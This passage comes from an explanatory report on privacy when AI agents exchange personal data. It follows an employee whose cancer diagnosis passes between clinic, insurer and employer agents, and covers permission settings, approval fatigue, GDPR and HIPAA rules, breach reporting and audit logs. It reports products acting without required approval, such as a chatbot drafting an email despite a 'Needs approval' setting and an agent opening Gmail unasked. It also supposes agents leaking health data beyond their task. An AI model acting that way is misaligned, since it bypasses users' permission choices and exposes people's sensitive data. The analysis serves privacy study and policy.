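| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that required permission | It always asked, and users could not approve actions in advance |
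| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking, which chat mode could not do |
| Codex | Approval of actions, or an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer was off by default and, once on, covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen "Needs approval" for that action. Its log marked the request as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft discloses nothing to its intended recipient, but the example shows that a product may not enforce the permission setting it displays.

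None of the five products let users write their own rules. The employee could allow or block sending email, but she had no setting for "tell the rota agent only which hours I cannot work". In contextual integrity terms, by allowing email she would approve a tool without specifying the information type, recipient or transmission principle.

### Why broad grants and frequent prompts both fail

A user who grants broad permission once has to decide before knowing which information flows it will allow. Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, apparently without realising that this covered giving a buyer his address. Some grants involve even less thought. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (rohitraj.tech, 2026) describes a new arrangement for companies in which an employee can authorise every MCP server the company has approved just by logging in.

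Grants also tend to grow. Under MCP's rules, a program that needs another scope should request it together with the scopes it requested earlier, so that it does not lose them. An assistant that started with access to the employee's calendar can therefore end up with a token for her calendar, contacts and mail. The procedure does not remove a scope when the task that needed it is over.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that OAuth and similar systems assume predictable applications and a single authenticated user or machine. A conventional calendar program with permission to read an employee's entries displays them in much the same way every day, but an agent with that permission may display them one day and quote one to the employee's manager the next.

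An assistant that asks before every action avoids some of these problems. A prompt can show the actual recipient and text of an email, so a careful user could judge the whole flow. But people who see many prompts stop reading them. Suppose the employee's assistant asks for approval 30 times a week for six weeks, and three of the 180 messages are inappropriate. If she reads one prompt in ten and approves the rest without reading them, she will catch 0.3 of the three on average, even if she never misjudges a message she reads.

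The Frontier Model Forum warns that when people click through approvals, the approvals may give only the appearance of oversight. They may also shift blame to the user, since the company can say the user approved the message. Having a language model review the actions reduces the number of approval prompts, but Michael and Roesner found that users often had little control over these reviewers and sometimes didn't know there was one.

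Research prototypes have not solved this either. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined policies and predictable enforcement. No system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products allowed this at least partly.

A narrower standing permission would avoid some of the faults of both approaches. The employee could agree in advance that her assistant may tell the rota agent which hours she cannot work, only for scheduling and only until 21 February. The assistant would then send routine answers without asking and consult her only about messages outside that permission. This still requires software to recognise when a sentence contains more than her hours, and such software makes mistakes.

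Even perfect permission settings on her own assistant could not stop the insurer's claims agent from disclosing her diagnosis to the supermarket. The claims agent works for the insurer, so if it asked anyone to approve its reply, it would ask a claims handler, not her.

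## What privacy law requires when agents share data

The employee has no say in what the insurer's claims agent writes, but the insurer has legal duties towards her. Privacy laws restrict who may pass on which information and under what conditions, so the five parameters of contextual integrity can also describe these laws.

### Which parameters each law fixes

The table covers rules from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two US laws, HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The last column gives the transmission principle.

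| Rule | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, purpose limitation | Almost any organisation | Not fixed | Any living person | Any personal data | Only for purposes compatible with the original one |
| GDPR, sensitive data | Almost any organisation | Not fixed | Any living person | Health, religion, sexual orientation and a few others | Only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent |
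| HIPAA | Most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Depends on the purpose | Mainly patients | Identifiable health information | Only for a listed purpose or with a signed authorisation |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Companies outside the sender's group | Individual customers | Non-public personal information | Only after notice and a chance to object |

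The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, so it still protects a diagnosis after a clinic sends it to an insurer. HIPAA applies only to certain organisations, and its protection can end when one of them sends the information to someone else. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a customer who ignores a financial institution's privacy notice has in effect agreed to the sharing it describes.

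### Purpose and necessity under the GDPR

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later for an incompatible one. If the supermarket's manager has the rota agent rank candidates for a promotion, and the agent takes the employee's four-hour limit into account, the purpose has changed even though no data has left the supermarket. Unless the employee consents or a law authorises the new use, the supermarket must apply the five-factor compatibility test in Article 6.

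The first factor is the link between the two purposes, but planning shifts has little to do with choosing a supervisor. The second is the context in which the supermarket collected the data, including its relationship with her. She gave her hours because she had to, and would not expect them to count against her. The third is the nature of the data, which here concern her health. The fourth is the possible consequences, which include losing the promotion. The last is safeguards such as encryption, which don't help here because the manager has to know whose hours they are. The new use is almost certainly incompatible with the original purpose.

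The second factor comes close to contextual integrity. However, the organisation that wants to use the data carries out the test itself, and often nobody else looks at the result until someone complains.

Data minimisation, also in Article 5, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The rule also applies within an organisation. If the insurer's coordinating agent gives a worker agent the whole claim file when the worker needs only the return date, the insurer may infringe the rule even though no other person or company has seen the file. It is much less clear whether this violates contextual integrity, so AgentLeak's strict scoring of internal messages has a better basis in European law than in Nissenbaum's theory.

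Article 25 requires data protection by design. An organisation must build these principles into a system when deciding how it will work, taking account of cost and risk. By default, the system should use only the data needed for each purpose and limit who can see them. For example, a calendar tool could return free hours without event titles. Telling an agent to protect privacy would be weaker evidence of compliance, since Staab and colleagues found that such an instruction barely changed how often agents leaked data.

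Health data need extra protection under Article 9, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets the term broadly. In 2003 it held that a Swedish church volunteer had published health data by mentioning on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The employee's four-hour limit is therefore probably health data too, so even the appropriate reply to the rota agent needs an exception. The supermarket could use the exception for duties under employment law, if national law provides for it.

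In 2022 the court ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. The case was about an official's public declaration of interests, in which a partner's name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A request to keep the employee off the fish counter might also count, but it is unclear how strong the hint has to be. If her manager merely guesses that she has had cancer, the GDPR probably doesn't apply to that guess, because the law covers only automated processing and filing systems.

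### Who answers for each agent

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Software cannot be either one, so the role belongs to the person or organization responsible for the agent.

| Agent | Who is responsible for its use | Role of the software supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's records agent | The clinic, as controller | Processor, if it follows the clinic's instructions |
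| Insurer's claims agent | The insurer, as a separate controller | Processor, if it follows the insurer's instructions |
| Supermarket's rota agent | The supermarket, as controller | Processor, if it follows the supermarket's instructions |
| Employee's assistant | Her own use is probably exempt as a personal activity | Controller for anything it decides itself, such as keeping her mail to improve its models |

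The supermarket pays for the insurance policy, but this does not make the insurer its processor, because the insurer decides how to assess claims. A processor that starts using data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. This would happen if the company behind the rota agent trained its models on staff messages without instructions from the supermarket.

Under the exemption for personal activities, one of the clearest inappropriate flows in the example may occur without any sender breaking the law. Suppose the employee's assistant writes to the supermarket, "At the oncology clinic until one o'clock on Thursday." The employee is exempt, and the information is about her anyway. The assistant's provider might be liable for a badly designed product if it is a controller, but it could argue that it only carried out her request. The supermarket did nothing wrong by receiving the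 message, although it should not keep or use the clinic's name, which it does not need for planning shifts.

A controller also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including consent, a contract and a legal obligation. Sharing data with another controller often requires a new legal basis.

| Use or transfer | Is a new legal basis necessary? |
|---|---|
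| The clinic stores the letter with a software supplier acting as its processor | No, but the two need a contract |
| The clinic sends the insurer the diagnosis | Yes; both also need an exception for health data, such as her explicit consent |
| The insurer confirms the return date to the supermarket | The supermarket needs its own; the insurer may not, if this is compatible with handling the claim |
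| The insurer sends the supermarket the diagnosis | Yes, and neither is likely to have one |
| The supermarket uses her permitted hours to decide on a promotion | Yes, because the new purpose is incompatible |

### The same example in the United States

HIPAA lets a clinic share health information without the patient's signature for treatment, payment for care and its own operations. The employee's insurer replaces her wages and does not pay for her care, so the clinic would need her signed authorisation to share information with it. The form must identify the information, the sender, the recipient and the purpose, and state when the permission expires. Since the employee is the subject, the form specifies all five parameters of the information flow.

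For many other disclosures, the clinic must make reasonable efforts to share only the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. It may not send an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. For routine requests, the clinic can adopt a standard procedure, which its records agent could follow. The clinic must review other requests individually, which is hard to do with an agent that answers within seconds.

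The minimum necessary standard has large exceptions. It does not apply when a clinic sends information to another provider for treatment, to the patient, or to anyone under the patient's authorisation. It also does not apply to disclosures required by law or by HIPAA's technical rules, or to those made to the US health department for enforcement. The clinic sends the diagnosis to the insurer under an authorisation, so the wording of the form is the only real limit on what it can send. If the employee signed for "all records relating to my absence", the clinic could lawfully include notes about her low mood.

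HIPAA generally stops protecting the lymphoma diagnosis once this insurer has it, so the claims agent does not violate HIPAA by sharing it with the rota agent. HIPAA's definition of a health plan excludes policies that only replace income, and the authorisation form must state that the recipient may pass the information on.

State insurance rules may still forbid the message. Many states require insurers to get authorisation before they disclose health information, except for insurance functions such as servicing the policyholder. The supermarket is the policyholder, so the insurer could claim this exception, though it would struggle to explain why the supermarket needed the diagnosis.

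HIPAA doesn't usually cover the employee's assistant either, because its provider works for her, not the clinic. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires her employer to keep medical information confidential if it was obtained through a medical inquiry or examination. The employer may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions on her work, much as the norms in the example allow. But in 2012 a federal appeals court decided that this protection did not cover a worker whose employer had emailed to ask about an absence and who had replied by describing his migraines. The court did not consider the email a medical inquiry. If an assistant volunteers a medical reason, its owner could therefore lose legal protection as well as privacy.

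The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial institutions, is more permissive. Suppose the employee's bank has an agent that detects the insurer's payments into her account and tells an outside lender that she may need a loan. The payments strongly suggest that she has been ill. If the bank had sent her a notice about such sharing and she had not objected, the federal law would generally permit the message, but California's financial privacy law requires a customer's written consent before a bank shares such data with most outside companies. The same message could therefore be unlawful in California and lawful in another state, although customers probably have the same expectations in both.

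### When a disclosure is also a notifiable breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach requires a failure of security, but this includes mistakes by people authorized to access the data. In 2021 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of someone who mistakenly sent a list of course participants and their food preferences to 15 former participants instead of to a hotel. The EDPB treats this as a breach, though not one serious enough to report.

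An unlawful disclosure and a personal data breach can therefore coincide, but either can occur without the other.

| Event | Unlawful under the GDPR? | Personal data breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The claims agent accidentally includes the diagnosis in a reply to the rota agent | Very probably | Yes, if the insurer had not authorised the disclosure |
| The insurer instructs its agent to report diagnoses to employers | Yes | Doubtful, because its security worked as intended |
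| The manager uses her permitted hours in a promotion decision | Yes | No, if the manager already had access to them |
| A fire destroys the clinic's only copy of her file | Not necessarily | Yes, because the data are lost |

A controller must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. An employer's discovery of an employee's cancer would probably count as high risk. But the insurer has to notice the disclosure first, and measurements of agents show that a leaking message often completes its task, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

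The reporting rule may become looser. In 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports to regulators only when the risk is high. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but negotiations on a final text had not begun, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

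HIPAA presumes that any disclosure it does not permit is a breach, unless the organisation can show a low probability that someone compromised the information. The US Federal Trade Commission goes further for some health apps that HIPAA does not cover. In 2023 it treated GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on medicines, as having failed to report a breach when it shared users' health data with advertisers, even though there was no break-in. Whether the same rule covers a general assistant that reads medical letters is untested.

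### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. The new risks it lists include organisations defining purposes too broadly so that an agent can do open-ended work, and agents processing more personal information than their instructions require. It also warns that agents may infer sensitive information without anyone intending it. Its examples of poor design include agents connected to databases they do not need and systems with no control over further sharing. An insurer whose agent opens the full claim file to answer a question about a date would be giving the agent access it does not need, and might also lack control over further sharing.

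The ICO insists that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. Its report is not formal guidance, however (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*), and does not prescribe how to reduce the risks (Data Protection Report, *Agentic AI*, 2026). The ICO planned to monitor agents throughout 2026 and help companies understand what the law requires of them (ICO, 2026).

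In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen sees a deeper conflict, because privacy law relies on consent and defined purposes while agents can pursue open-ended goals and create their own workflows. This is a serious problem for a personal assistant meant to help with whatever comes up. It is much less serious for the rota agent, because planning shifts is a defined purpose and the supermarket can restrict the agent to the data it needs for that.

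In October 2026 Spain's regulator, the AEPD, advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review what agents remember, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). The AEPD's guide, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, recommends giving an agent access to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and letting it read but not send or change things without approval. It also recommends that users ask where an agent sends their data and whether its work affects anyone else. The last question is relevant to the employee's sister, whose letters are in the same mailbox.

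In South Korea, Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use agents. Eight considered the legal status and responsibility of the parties uncertain, and seven were unsure how much of a user's authority an agent could take over. Six were unsure for what purposes they could use information an agent generates or combines, and six were unsure about storing and deleting conversation logs and long-term memory. The organisations usually had a person approve external data transfers. The country's privacy regulator planned to publish a guide by the end of 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*.

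International bodies have also begun to take positions. The Global Privacy Assembly, a group of privacy regulators worldwide, adopted a resolution on agentic AI in November 2026, according to *AI and Education* by CNIL, France's privacy regulator. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind companies or courts. The Council of Europe drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents and chatbot memory, with adoption also planned for November 2026, according to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). The EDPB has guidelines on controllers, breaches and data protection by design, but apparently none specifically on agents.

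California will enforce new rules for automated decisions from 1 January 2027. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions must give notice beforehand, explain the outcome, and offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human, according to Min's *The ADM moment*. The rules could help an employee who lost a promotion because of an agent's assessment, but they do not determine which information one agent may send another.

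### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published penalty for an inappropriate disclosure by an agent that had permission to use the data. Rocha (2026), in *Proteção de Dados espanhola recebeu primeiro alerta sobre um ataque*, reports that Spain's regulator had received its first notification of an attack carried out through an AI agent, which changed data and accessed invoices. That incident involved an intruder, so it was a breach in the ordinary sense.

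The closest precedents involve disclosures by people, not AI agents. In 2017, a New York hospital, St. Luke's-Roosevelt, paid $387,200 to settle a HIPAA case after staff faxed a patient's records, including his HIV status, to his employer. He had asked them to use a post office box. Nobody had broken in, and the staff were allowed to handle the file. If a clinic's records agent mistakenly sent a patient's letter to the patient's employer, the clinic could hardly defend itself by saying that software had chosen the address.

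There is no such precedent for cumulative disclosure. A regulator that separately examined the messages about the employee's Thursday mornings, the fish counter and the stockroom might find each one necessary for the rota.

### What contracts can add

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between a data controller and its processor. The contract must limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions, require security, and provide for audits and for the deletion or return of the data. The processor needs the controller's permission to bring in another processor, must impose the same duties on it, and remains liable to the controller if the second processor fails to meet them. HIPAA requires similar contracts between a clinic and its suppliers.

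The clinic and the insurer are separate controllers, so the GDPR does not generally require a contract between them. They could still agree on rules that no statute states precisely:

- The claims agent may confirm a return date to an employer, but only from a separate field and never by summarising the claim file.
- The insurer may not give a diagnosis to a policyholder, even one that asks for a claims report.
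- The insurer tells the clinic within 24 hours if either rule fails.

Terms like these can specify who may receive the data, which the GDPR leaves open, and software could carry them in machine-readable form. In the US, they could also protect data held by an insurer that HIPAA does not cover. However, a contract does not detect leaks, and it binds only the parties. The employee did not sign this contract, so national law determines whether she could enforce it. The clinic could sue, but it has lost little.

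Contracts can also work against her. The supermarket bought the policy and may have negotiated a right to detailed reports on claims. In the EU, such a clause would not give the insurer a legal basis for revealing her diagnosis, but in the US it could strengthen the insurer's argument that it was only servicing the policyholder.

### Responsibility along a chain of suppliers

The claims agent may run on one company's model, in another company's framework, with a third company's mail tool. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that the difficulty comes from existing laws assigning duties to particular roles, which do not match a workflow that passes through many suppliers, rather than from a lack of regulation. The paper also lists requirements for human oversight, including the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, and the authority to act. A claims handler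 at the insurer might have the authority but see only the final reply, while the tool call that went wrong is in a supplier's log.

The GDPR makes this problem much smaller for the employee. Under Article 82, each controller or processor responsible for the same harmful processing is liable to her for all of the damage, and can then recover a share from the others. She can therefore claim against the insurer without first working out whether the model or the mail tool caused the leak. The insurer escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

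She will have trouble finding out that someone revealed her diagnosis. If her manager starts treating her differently, she may suspect it but not know whether the source was the clinic, the insurer, her own assistant or a colleague. Each has its own records, and each can truthfully say that the others also knew.

### Why tracing a leak creates more data

Audit logs would help a person whose data an insurer has shared. Since a 2023 Court of Justice ruling, she can generally insist that the insurer name the actual recipients, not just categories such as "business partners". The insurer can answer reliably only if it has kept track of who received the data. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

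However, a log detailed enough to settle the matter is also a new store of sensitive data. Suppose the claims agent opens the employee's file before each of 40 replies, and the log saves everything the model reads. The word "lymphoma" would then be in at least 40 log entries, even if it never appeared in a reply. The insurer's technicians and the company that hosts the log may be able to search those entries.

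*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests layered audit trails, restricted access to incident records and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. For the insurer, the first layer could record each message's time, sender, recipient and types of information, and the rule that allowed it. The second could keep the encrypted full text for 90 days, accessible only after a complaint.

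The first layer relies on software to classify the information in each message, and the software can make mistakes. If it overlooks the diagnosis in "Lymphoma claim: return confirmed for 11 January", it will let the message through and log only a return date. An auditor who reads only the first layer will find nothing wrong. Checking the classification requires the message text, so the insurer has to keep at least some text that it would otherwise delete under data minimisation.

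Replacing the text with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from it, does not avoid the conflict. An auditor can use a hash to check that a surviving message has not been altered, but not to read a deleted one. A plain hash of a short entry, such as the name of an illness, is also not confidential, because anyone with a list of illnesses can hash each one and look for a match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this, but someone then has to protect the key.

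How long the insurer keeps the text also matters. The employee returns on 11 January, and the promotion decision might come in June. With a 90-day limit, the insurer would have deleted any message from January by early May, before she had a reason to ask for it.
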